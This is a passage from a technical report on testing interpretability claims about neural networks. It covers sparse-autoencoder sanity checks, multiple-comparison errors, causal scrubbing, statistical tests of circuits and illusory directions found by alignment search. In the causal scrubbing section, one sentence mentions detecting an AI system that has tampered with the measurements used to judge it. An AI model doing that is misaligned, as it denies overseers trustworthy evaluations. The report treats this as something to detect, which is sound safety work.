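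H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

With logarithms to base 2, a feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random networks, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Entropy cannot replace the label score, because the control's features, which were mostly noise, also had high entropy. High entropy and an accurate label together are better evidence of learning than either alone.

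### Random parts inside the autoencoder

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random. An autoencoder's encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder gives each feature a direction and adds the directions up to rebuild the original activation. If standard scores depend on learning the right features, fixing one of these parts at random values should lower those scores considerably.

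A language model used the labels to judge whether passages activated each autoencoder feature from Gemma-2-2B. It was right 90% of the time for a fully trained autoencoder and 88% for one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points. The constrained autoencoder also matched the fully trained one in a test of whether researchers could cleanly edit Gemma-2-2B's factual answers.

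Keeping each direction "close" to its starting point still allowed it to turn by up to 37 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space this large are almost at right angles, so a direction could start out unrelated to a real feature and reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it (1 means the same direction). The encoder was also free to learn. This baseline is therefore far from random, and its success does not show that training is irrelevant. When the researchers fixed the encoder completely, only about 30% of the features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time. When they fixed the decoder completely, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained version.

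A test with known answers gives stronger evidence against the usual measures. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would normally count as a good result. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The features they recovered were mainly the most common ones.

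The researchers say they are criticising how people evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves. Randomising the autoencoder tests whether it had to learn its features, while randomising the language model tests whether the features depend on what the language model learned, so an analyst needs both comparisons to make both claims.

### How chance produces meaningful units

An autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 73,728 features, and Korznikov and colleagues note that almost any concept will match some of them by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 demonstration of this problem, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many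 places without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a BERT network whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing about reviews or language. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged the activations for each sentence. They then searched the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and found several that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative.

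To see how easily this can happen, consider testing attention heads instead. The standard BERT and GPT-2 small each have 144. Suppose an analyst tests every head for a property that none of them tracks, using a test with a 5% false alarm rate. The expected number of heads that pass is

144 × 0.05 = 7.2

If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one head passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or more than 99.9%. On average, about seven heads would pass, and the analyst can then choose the one whose layer or attention pattern makes the most sense and tell a convincing story about it.

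The simplest correction is to divide the allowed false alarm rate by the number of tests. Each head would then have to pass a test with a false alarm rate of 0.05/144, or about 0.035%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The correction works only if the analyst counts every unit examined, including those dismissed after a quick look.

Correcting for chance does not remove the structure that a random network inherits from its input. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the random network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than guessing. A random network can still pass on which words a sentence contains, and words such as "terrible" say something about sentiment. To allow for this, the researchers propose comparing the trained network with many random copies:

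p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

One study tested how well each layer of a trained BERT predicted sentiment, compared with 100 random copies of the network. Every layer clearly did better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Training may still have made a difference, since such a test can miss small effects.

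Combining the two corrections can require many random networks. To reach a threshold of 0.05/144 with this formula, an analyst would need at least 2,879. The analyst can use far fewer by comparing the best of the 144 heads in the trained network with the best of the 144 in each random one. Each random network then has as many chances as the trained one to produce a good result by luck, and 20 random networks are enough for a test at the 5% level.

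### A procedure for labelling a unit

An analyst who wants to guard against these errors can label a unit as follows:

1. **Separate the data.** Set aside some text for testing before writing the label. Use examples from the full range of activations, not only the strongest, and include some similar text that leaves the unit inactive.
2. **Write a rival label.** For neuron 221, the rivals might be "questions about songs" and "text containing quoted titles". Decide in advance which borderline cases each label covers.
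3. **Look for false positives.** Write new inputs that fit the label, including unusual ones, and count how many activate the unit.
4. **Look for misses.** Sample inputs that activate the unit at different strengths, and have someone who did not write the label judge whether it covers them.
5. **Try counterexamples.** Test inputs that fit one label but not its rival, then revise the label and test it again on fresh text. OpenAI found that having GPT-4 suggest counterexamples and revise its labels raised their scores.
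6. **Use a second corpus.** Choose a different kind of text, such as novels after Quora questions. If the label fails there, limit the claim to the first kind of text or drop it.
7. **Run a null baseline.** Repeat the whole procedure on random directions and on an untrained network. If the label concerns an autoencoder's feature, also try an autoencoder with random parts.
8. **Count the candidates.** Report how many units were examined, and compare the best of them with the best from an equally large search of the baseline.

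Testing labels costs much more than writing them. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give, labelling a million features costs about $200, while a detection test with 100 passages per feature would cost about $5,900. Few analysts will run all eight steps on every feature, but an explanation of a particular behaviour usually depends on only a few features, so their labels are the ones to test in full.

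## Testing a circuit hypothesis with causal scrubbing

An explanation of a behaviour usually combines several labelled parts. All the labels can be roughly right even if the explanation of how the parts work together is wrong, so researchers also need to test the hypothesis as a whole. They have usually designed their own ablations for each case, which lets them choose tests that their favoured hypothesis is likely to pass.

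*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 write-up from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a procedure that leaves the analyst less choice. The analyst writes down a hypothesis, and an algorithm works out which activations should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. The algorithm then swaps as many of them as it can at once and measures how well the network still performs.

### From a hypothesis to a set of swaps

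Suppose a network receives three numbers and outputs "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The analyst writes the hypothesis as a graph. One node checks the first number, another checks the second, and a third outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. The analyst then maps each node to a part of the network. Any part without a matching node, such as one that reads the third number, is unimportant under the hypothesis.

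The algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Work backwards from the output. Replace the activation of each part in the hypothesis with one from a random input that gives the matching node the same value. For the part that checks the first number, (8, 0, 4) will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Replace everything the hypothesis leaves out with activations from any random input.
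4. Compare the network's output with the right answer for the reference input.
5. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the results.

Redwood's researchers prefer replacing a part's activations with those from other inputs, rather than with zeros or averages, because they want to know whether the part carries relevant information, not whether the network could work without it. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical network trained with parts randomly switched off. It normally relies on part 2 but uses part 3 as a backup when part 2 is off. Setting part 2 to zero triggers the backup, so part 2 appears not to matter. Replacing part 2's activation with one from another input doesn't trigger the backup, so performance falls, which shows that the network was using part 2.

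### Loss recovered

Loss is a measure of a network's error, and lower is better. Redwood's researchers report how much of the network's advantage over a baseline survives the swaps:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − loss after the swaps) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The usual baseline is the loss after randomly shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs. A hypothesis that preserves performance perfectly scores 100%, and one that does only as well as shuffling scores 0%. Scores can fall outside this range.

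For a small example, take a network that reads a number from 1 to 6 and outputs "yes" if it is greater than 3. It makes no mistakes. An analyst wrongly believes that it checks whether the number is greater than 4, so the analyst's hypothesis makes 1, 2, 3 and 4 interchangeable, and also 5 and 6. Swapping 5 and 6 does no harm. But 1, 2 and 3 each receive the activation for 4 a quarter of the time, and 4 receives one of theirs three quarters of the time. With the error rate as the loss, the result is

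3/6 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 3/4 = 25%

Shuffled outputs are wrong half the time, so the loss recovered is (50 − 25)/(50 − 0), or 50%. The swaps show that the analyst's rule is mistaken, even though it gives the network's answer for five of the six numbers.

### The textbook account of induction

Redwood's researchers tried the method on induction, in which a language model predicts that a repeated sequence will continue as it did before. For example, after a passage that mentions "Mr. Dursley" and ends with "Mrs. Durs", the model should predict "ley".

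In the textbook account, a head in the first layer copies each token's identity to the next position. At the second "urs", an induction head in the next layer attends to an earlier position that follows the same token. That position holds "ley", which the head copies to the output. An attention head works by matching a query from the current position against keys from earlier positions, then copying values from the positions that match. In the simplest version of the account, the induction head's query and values come directly from the tokens, and its keys come only from the first-layer head.

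*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes tests of this account on a two-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. Giving the two induction heads activations from unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers used the higher figure as their baseline and measured how much of the gap each hypothesis recovered:

| Hypothesis | Query only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
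|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also lets the query and keys depend on the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leaves four first-layer heads untouched | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Instead treats three of those heads as reading only the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

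An analyst who tested only the values would have seen 90% recovered and might have accepted the simple account, but it recovered 35% when tested as a whole. The account omitted that the heads match several tokens in a row and use information from first-layer heads that attend to other copies of the current token.

The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one that scored 91% because the latter left four heads untouched and so made no claim about how those heads work. Even the last hypothesis mainly concerns which information reaches the induction heads and doesn't specify what they do with it.

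The researchers also asked some of the people who had published the textbook account to guess how much the simple version would recover, and their guesses were roughly right. This is an anecdote about a few people, but they evidently did not mistake the simple version for a complete explanation.

### Balanced brackets

The other test used a three-layer network that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced, with almost no errors. A programmer might solve this by keeping a running count of open brackets. A string is balanced if the count ends at zero and never falls below zero. The researchers believed two of the network's heads checked whether the count ended at zero and a third checked whether it ever fell below zero.

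This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss. But plots of the heads' outputs showed that the two counting heads also reacted to strings that begin with a closing bracket, even when the totals matched. Adding this check to the hypothesis raised the recovered loss to 93%. The researchers acknowledged that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. They found the correction through the plots, and causal scrubbing then confirmed it.

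The score fell as the hypothesis became more detailed. Redwood Research reported 88% when the hypothesis specified how the counting heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third head instead, and 72% when it specified both.

A score of 72% is less impressive than it sounds. The shuffled baseline had a loss of 4.30, the original network 0.0003 and the network with all the swaps 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. On the same scale, that program scores

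(4.30 − 0.57) / (4.30 − 0.0003) ≈ 87%

The most detailed hypothesis therefore scored lower than a program that doesn't use the brackets at all. The researchers later said they should have reported this comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful, because the swapped network was very confident and the loss is very high for confident mistakes. The swapped network's accuracy gives this view some support, since it was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

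Percentages from different experiments are not directly comparable, because the induction tests used a different baseline. One of the Redwood Research authors later wrote that it was a mistake to think the scores were easy to interpret: "I don't really know what those numbers mean."

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between hypotheses that make the same inputs interchangeable. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the repeated name is always the name that appears last. The hypothesis that a head represents the repeated name therefore permits the same swaps as the hypothesis that it represents the final name, so both get the same score.

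The hypothesis's level of detail matters too. If one node of the graph is "sort the list", every sorting method fits it. Breaking the node into steps can distinguish between them, but only if the analyst thinks to do so.

A vague hypothesis passes easily because it permits few swaps. The hypothesis that the network's output indicates whether the string is balanced scores 100% on the bracket task, since it allows swaps only between strings with the same answer. A hypothesis with very narrow conditions can also pass easily. If it depends on particular names at several positions, only one passage in the data may have them all, which leaves nothing to swap. A high score is therefore informative only if the hypothesis permitted swaps that could have lowered the score.

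Errors can also cancel out. Researchers who tested the method on small artificial programs built one that adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either +1 or −1. Suppose an analyst believes that the program ignores the last number, which makes +1 and −1 interchangeable:

- Half the time the swap changes nothing, and the error stays at 2.
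- A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1, which lowers the total by 2 and happens to correct the mistake, so the error is 0.
- A quarter of the time +1 replaces −1, and the error rises to 4.

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

In the language model GPT-2 small, two of the heads that Wang and colleagues found favour the wrong name. A hypothesis that leaves them out makes the rest of the circuit look better than it is, which can hide the fact that a helpful part is missing too. In the bracket experiments, making the hypothesis more specific in one way raised its score from 77% to 84%, although added detail should normally lower the score. The change split some activations into pieces and drew each piece from a different string, which diluted the signals that had been causing errors, so the researchers did not accept the gain as genuine.

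Comparing outputs input by input would catch the faulty adding program, because half of its answers change. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* defends comparing averages, arguing that a network's behaviour includes random noise, which an explanation of its performance should not have to reproduce. Critics reply that something with no average effect on one set of inputs may matter on another.

### Letting an adversary extend the hypothesis

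As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an adversary, a person or a program, add detail to the hypothesis. Each addition rules out some swaps. If the score then rises or falls a lot, the original hypothesis left out something that matters.

This would have detected the suspicious gain in the bracket experiments. The adversary could require all the pieces of an activation to come from the same string, which would return the score to 77%. The more specific hypothesis also permits this choice.

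An adversary that can only restrict the swaps would not catch the faulty adding program. No matter which restrictions it chooses, replacing +1 with −1 remains exactly as common as the reverse, so the average error stays at 2. A stronger adversary could choose the most damaging swap the hypothesis allows. Always replacing −1 with +1 raises the error on those lists to 4 and exposes the mistake.

The appendix describes several unsolved problems. An adversary may want to divide the network's computation into different steps than the analyst did, and the researchers do not know a general way to combine two such hypotheses. They have no settled way to reward specific hypotheses, and explanations that survive the process may be too complicated for people to understand. They suspect that no efficient test can reject every false explanation, so even a hypothesis that passes should remain open to later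 objections.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

A score is easier to interpret if the analyst decides in advance what counts as passing. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
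- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should have no statistical relationship to the full model's.
- **Minimality:** every connection should matter more than a useless one. To estimate how much a useless connection matters, the researchers add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its connections.

They applied the tests to two circuits in networks built from known programs and four that researchers had discovered in trained models. One of these four predicts variable names in the documentation of Python code. Another completes phrases such as "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

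| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The indirect object and later-year circuits reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% the size of the full model, so the failures do not mean that the discovered circuits are arbitrary. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect object circuit, and about 50% from the later-year circuit, without making either less faithful. An analyst who had a sensible story for each of those connections would have been explaining unnecessary parts of the circuit.

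Passing is weaker evidence than the table suggests. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes unless the data show a problem, so it is easier to pass with less data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss real differences. The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit could pass even if it did much better than the model on half the inputs and much worse on the rest.

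Researchers often use removal tests to show that a circuit matters. Here, when the replacement activations came from altered sentences, removing the whole model oddly did less damage on the indirect object and later-year tasks than removing the circuit alone. This did not happen when the replacements were zeros. Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the test's settings.

### Simplified models on new inputs

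All these tests use inputs similar to those the analyst has already studied. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a simplified version of a network that matches the original on familiar inputs also matches it on new ones.

The researchers trained two-layer networks on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. Each network had to predict which type of bracket should close next, and an attention head in its second layer helped by finding the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The researchers simplified this head by keeping only the few directions along which its queries and keys varied most, a common step before plotting and interpreting them.

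With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. The simplification seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that the network needed for harder strings. An analyst who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated how well the original handles new patterns.

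Another simplification had the opposite effect. The head normally spreads its attention over several positions, and the researchers made it attend only to the highest-scoring one, which is close to the rule a person would write down. The simplified version matched the original on new patterns and did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. The isolated circuit that Nainani and colleagues tested also outperformed the network it was supposed to explain.

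Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Simplifying one head, which behaved like an induction head, reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. However, the researchers found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java code, so new inputs do not always expose a difference. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time.

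Passing causal scrubbing supports a hypothesis only for the kind of input tested, because the algorithm draws activations only from the data it is given. An analyst should repeat the test on a different kind of input before using the hypothesis to predict what the network will do outside the original data.

### Causal scrubbing in 2025 and 2026

Recent surveys still recommend causal scrubbing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe it as a form of ablation that starts from a hypothesis, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists it as one of two popular ways to check that a circuit causes a behaviour. The other is the interchange intervention, which Méloux and colleagues used to match algorithms to neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

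Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months after publishing the method. In a later review, one of the Redwood Research authors wrote that few people had built on it and suggested three reasons: it is awkward to implement, researchers in the field pay little attention to whether explanations are faithful, and "it makes your explanations look bad". If the last reason is right, researchers have an incentive to avoid the tests most likely to expose flaws in a plausible explanation. But this is one author's impression, and nobody has measured how many researchers avoided the method for that reason. Another author replied that people had used it successfully on small models, including to check an explanation of how a model does modular arithmetic, and that this explanation held up well.

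The method also takes a lot of compute. It evaluates each part of the network once for every path from that part to the output, so in the worst case the compute required grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

Much current work instead uses programs that search for circuits automatically. One, ACDC, was inspired by causal scrubbing but needs only a set of inputs and a measure of performance. The benchmark *MIB* compares such programs by combining their faithfulness scores across tasks. These programs are convenient when the analyst has no hypothesis, but the circuit they return shows only which parts matter, and the analyst must still interpret it. The review recommends judging research on a network's internals by its success at practical tasks, such as detecting when an AI system has tampered with the measurements people use to judge it. A method can succeed at such a task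 without fully explaining the network.

Other researchers are trying to make the existing tests more reliable. *Position* (2026) calls for studies to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, for example that patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, objects to reporting a single score without a margin of error, particularly when researchers watch the results come in and decide when to stop. For scores between 0 and 1, the simplest margin at 95% confidence after n tests is

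√(ln(40) / 2n)

The bracket experiments used 2,000 sets of swaps, which gives a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on accuracy. That margin is valid only if the researcher fixes the number of tests beforehand. Asiaee gives margins that allow for checking the results after every test. The simplest is about 7 points after 2,000 sets, and a more elaborate version needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests to reach a conclusion. Researchers can also test more of the inputs where the hypothesis seems to fail, then reweight the results so that the average still describes the original mix of inputs.

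A precise score does not help an analyst choose between hypotheses that share it. *ScrubID* addresses this by measuring how much near-optimal circuits disagree and how much the resulting circuit changes when the search is repeated. The analyst could report these figures alongside the circuit, so readers know how many other circuits would have passed.

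## Searching activations for an expected variable

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis after the analyst has matched its steps to parts of the network. An analyst who has only an algorithm in mind has to find those parts first, and can use a program to search for them. The program is designed to find confirmation, because it looks for the place where the network behaves most as the algorithm predicts.

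### Swapping a variable

Suppose an analyst expects a language model to add two-digit numbers the way children learn to, by adding the ones digits, carrying a one if necessary, and then adding the tens digits. The carry is a variable in this algorithm, equal to 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If the analyst runs the algorithm on 27 + 64 with the carry from 18 + 11, it outputs 81 instead of 91. If some part of the model holds the carry, copying that part's activation from the model's run on 18 + 11 into its run on 27 + 64 should make the model answer 81 too.

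On the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues used interchange intervention accuracy, the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The score needs a baseline because, in a network that normally answers correctly, swaps that have no effect will still score about 50% if the algorithm predicts a changed output for half the pairs.

A network may spread a variable over many neurons, in which case the variable corresponds to a direction in activation space. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, describe distributed alignment search, a method that several of them had introduced a year earlier to find such directions:

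1. Choose a variable, a place in the network and the number of directions to look for.
2. Draw pairs of inputs, and run the algorithm with the variable swapped to get the target outputs.
3. Swap the network's activations along a trial direction, and measure how far its output is from the target.
4. Adjust the direction to reduce this gap, leaving the network's own weights alone, and repeat.
5. Measure interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

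For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

where b is the original activation and a is the one from the other input. Everything at right angles to v stays as it was.

Using this method, the researchers found that a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs carried out an intuitive algorithm exactly, although no individual neurons represented its variables. But searching over directions also gives more chances to find a misleading match, because there are infinitely many directions to try. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect mappings even when using only whole neurons.

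### A direction the network does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how a direction can pass a test for the wrong reason. In their smallest example, a network takes in a number x, sets three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The second unit is always 0, so the output is always x and comes from the third unit.

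Suppose the input is 1, and an analyst patches in activations from a run where the input was 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as expected. The analyst could instead patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), which does not involve the third unit at all. Scaled to length 1, this direction is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and the patch works as follows:

- The hidden units are (1, 0, 1) in the original run and (5, 0, 5) in the other.
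- Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
- Adding 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0), to the original units gives (3, 2, 1).
- The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

For any two inputs x and x', the patched units are ((x + x')/2, (x' − x)/2, x) and the output is x'. This direction therefore scores as well as the third unit, even though patching it leaves the third unit at its original value, x.

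Makelov and colleagues call the first unit disconnected because its value never affects the output. They call the second dormant because it is 0 for every input, although any other value would change the output. Patching either unit alone therefore has no effect. Patching along their sum does change the output, because it uses the variation in the first unit to push the second to a value it never normally takes. A search that looks only at the output gives no basis for choosing the third unit over this sum.

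An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. Activations still vary along many of these dimensions because the activations reflect information from earlier layers. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find such a direction in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components, even if the MLP layer isn't involved in the communication.

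To detect the problem, researchers can split a direction into the part that the layer's output weights map to zero and the remaining part, then patch along the remaining part alone. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on the part that the weights map to zero.

### Name positions and facts

Makelov and colleagues tried this on the indirect object task. In Wang and colleagues' account, the S-Inhibition Heads signal the position of the repeated name, and the Name Mover Heads use that signal to attend to the other name. Makelov and colleagues searched for the signal between these two groups of heads, both in an MLP layer that seemed to contribute little to the task and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

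They swapped activations between sentences that introduced the same two names in opposite orders. The swap should make the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. They measured how far the logit difference between the two names fell. A fall of 100% means that the two logits are equal on average, and a larger fall means that the wrong name's logit is higher.

| Patched activations | MLP layer: fall in logit difference | MLP layer: wrong answers | Residual stream: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: wrong answers |
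|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| All activations | −8% | 0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

For the residual stream, "later weights" means the weights that determine where three Name Mover Heads attend. The residual stream direction kept most of its effect after removing the part that doesn't affect those weights' output. Only the S-Inhibition Heads made a contribution along this direction that depended on the order of the names, which fits the explanation. The MLP layer direction lost most of its effect when the corresponding part was removed, and replacing the whole layer's activation made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

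Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones in a side calculation, searched again, and found a direction with an even larger effect. The result in the trained layer therefore reflects the layer's location more than what it learned. An analyst who saw only the 46.7% could have given a plausible explanation for it, because the layer is exactly where the position signal has to pass.

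They also studied facts in GPT-2 XL, using 40 pairs such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, they searched for a direction that would make the model replace one fact with the other, for example by completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Patching along these directions often worked, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part of each direction or replaced the MLP layer's whole activation.

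This may explain an earlier finding that researchers can change a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer, even a layer that does not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that, across a range of layers, such an edit is nearly equivalent to intervening along a single direction that relies heavily on a disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

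### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu and colleagues reject the term. They agree that these directions are common but regard them as facts about how a network arranges its activations. They also argue that the splitting test rejects sound explanations.

Their example is the third unit in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the number. Its direction is (0, 0, 1). The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction splits into (0, 0.4, 0.2), which affects the output, and (0, −0.4, 0.8), which does not. Patching from 5 into 1 along the first part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, or 20% of the full effect, so the third unit counts as an illusion by this test.

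The 20% depends on leaving that part at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and when the part is rescaled to that length, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the calculation gives the opposite result. The direction (1, 1, 0) also passes after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit does. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, and the broader objection holds. The test can be more informative in real MLP layers, which pass on hundreds of numbers instead of one.

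The choice of axes raises a harder problem, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst can describe the same three hidden units using rotated axes, one of which points along (1, 1, 0). The value on that axis is x/√2 and the output multiplies it by √2, so the number appears to travel along this axis, while the other two axes are disconnected and dormant. Wu and colleagues compare the network to the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two ways. Makelov and colleagues reply that, in a real language model, such a rotation would have to mix the activations of an MLP layer with those of the residual stream. They consider this unnatural because different components do different jobs. Their argument therefore depends on components being the right units for an explanation.

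Wu and colleagues also blame the way the experiments were trained and scored. Swaps along the direction in the MLP layer produced the predicted answer only 4.2% of the time, although GPT-2 small does the task correctly about 92% of the time. They interpret the low rate as a failure to find the variable. When they repeated the search, the rate was about 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, so an analyst using their score would have correctly chosen the residual stream.

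They add that a logit difference can halve without changing behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the test sentences was much larger than in that example, at about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1 for the right name. A fall of 46.7% would leave odds of about 6 to 1. The patch therefore had a real effect, but it was seldom large enough to change the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that the effect still matters, because several components usually share a signal and three with an effect this large would together change the answer.

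The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on that pair. Such a direction only has to match the trivial algorithm "return the other sentence's answer", and it would probably not work for any other fact. This criticism does not apply to the name experiment, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

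Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation and that the MLP layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel out. They think such cancellation is unlikely, partly because a layer with random weights gave the same result. They also accept that distributed alignment search can find sound directions, and recommend using it in the residual stream and checking its results by other means. Wu and colleagues accept that interchange intervention accuracy has limitations and that the examples have improved understanding of the method.

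They differ on whether an explanation has to follow the route that information takes on ordinary inputs or only has to predict how the network responds to interventions. A route that information takes only under patching is not part of the first kind of explanation, but by the second standard it is a discovery about the network. Someone who asks how GPT-2 small completes an ordinary sentence wants the first kind, and a high score on swaps does not guarantee that an explanation is of that kind.

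### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search normally assumes that a variable lies along straight directions, which may not always be true. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that store sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, although its authors knew of no pretrained large language model that stores and uses a variable in non-linear form.

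An analyst who worries about missing such variables could let the search use curved maps. A map here is a reversible function that translates the network's activations into new numbers, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. The analyst swaps those numbers and translates the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task perfectly matches every network that meets five conditions:

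- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The match is perfect because the map itself can carry out the algorithm, rather than finding it in the network. Each input produces distinct activations, so the map can identify the input, calculate the variable and write it in the expected place. After the swap, the map can calculate what the algorithm would now output and choose activations that make the network produce that output.

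The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They began with a small network that receives four items and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. One candidate algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the early layers much better than the third hidden layer, which is the last. That would suggest that the network checks the pairs in the early layers. With flexible maps, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly, so the fit no longer indicated where the checks happen. Flexible maps also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

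They then tested Pythia language models on the indirect object task. Their algorithm first checks whether the names follow the pattern A, B, A, B or A, B, B, A, and then picks the name that completes it. Flexible maps scored 100% on untrained models of all four sizes, even though these models could not do the task at all. The theorem does not cover this result, because it requires a network that solves the task.

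In practice, the maps did not fit every algorithm well. Another algorithm for the matching task begins by storing an exact copy of the first item, and it scored only about 50% even with a flexible map. When the researchers trained the map on 1,000 examples instead of 1.28 million, it fitted more than 99% of them. They concluded that their maps probably lacked the capacity to fit this algorithm in general.

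### When linear maps mislead

Requiring the map to be linear removes much of this freedom, but in *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found false variables with linear maps too. They searched a Pythia model for a variable that makes the verb singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman", even though English verbs agree with their subjects in number and not in gender.

The search succeeded because the learned map linked two directions in the model, one that separates male from female subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Swapping the gender therefore changed which verb form the model favoured. The researchers call such a link a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the inputs form two sufficiently tight groups along one direction and another direction steers the output, even if the network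 never connects the two directions.

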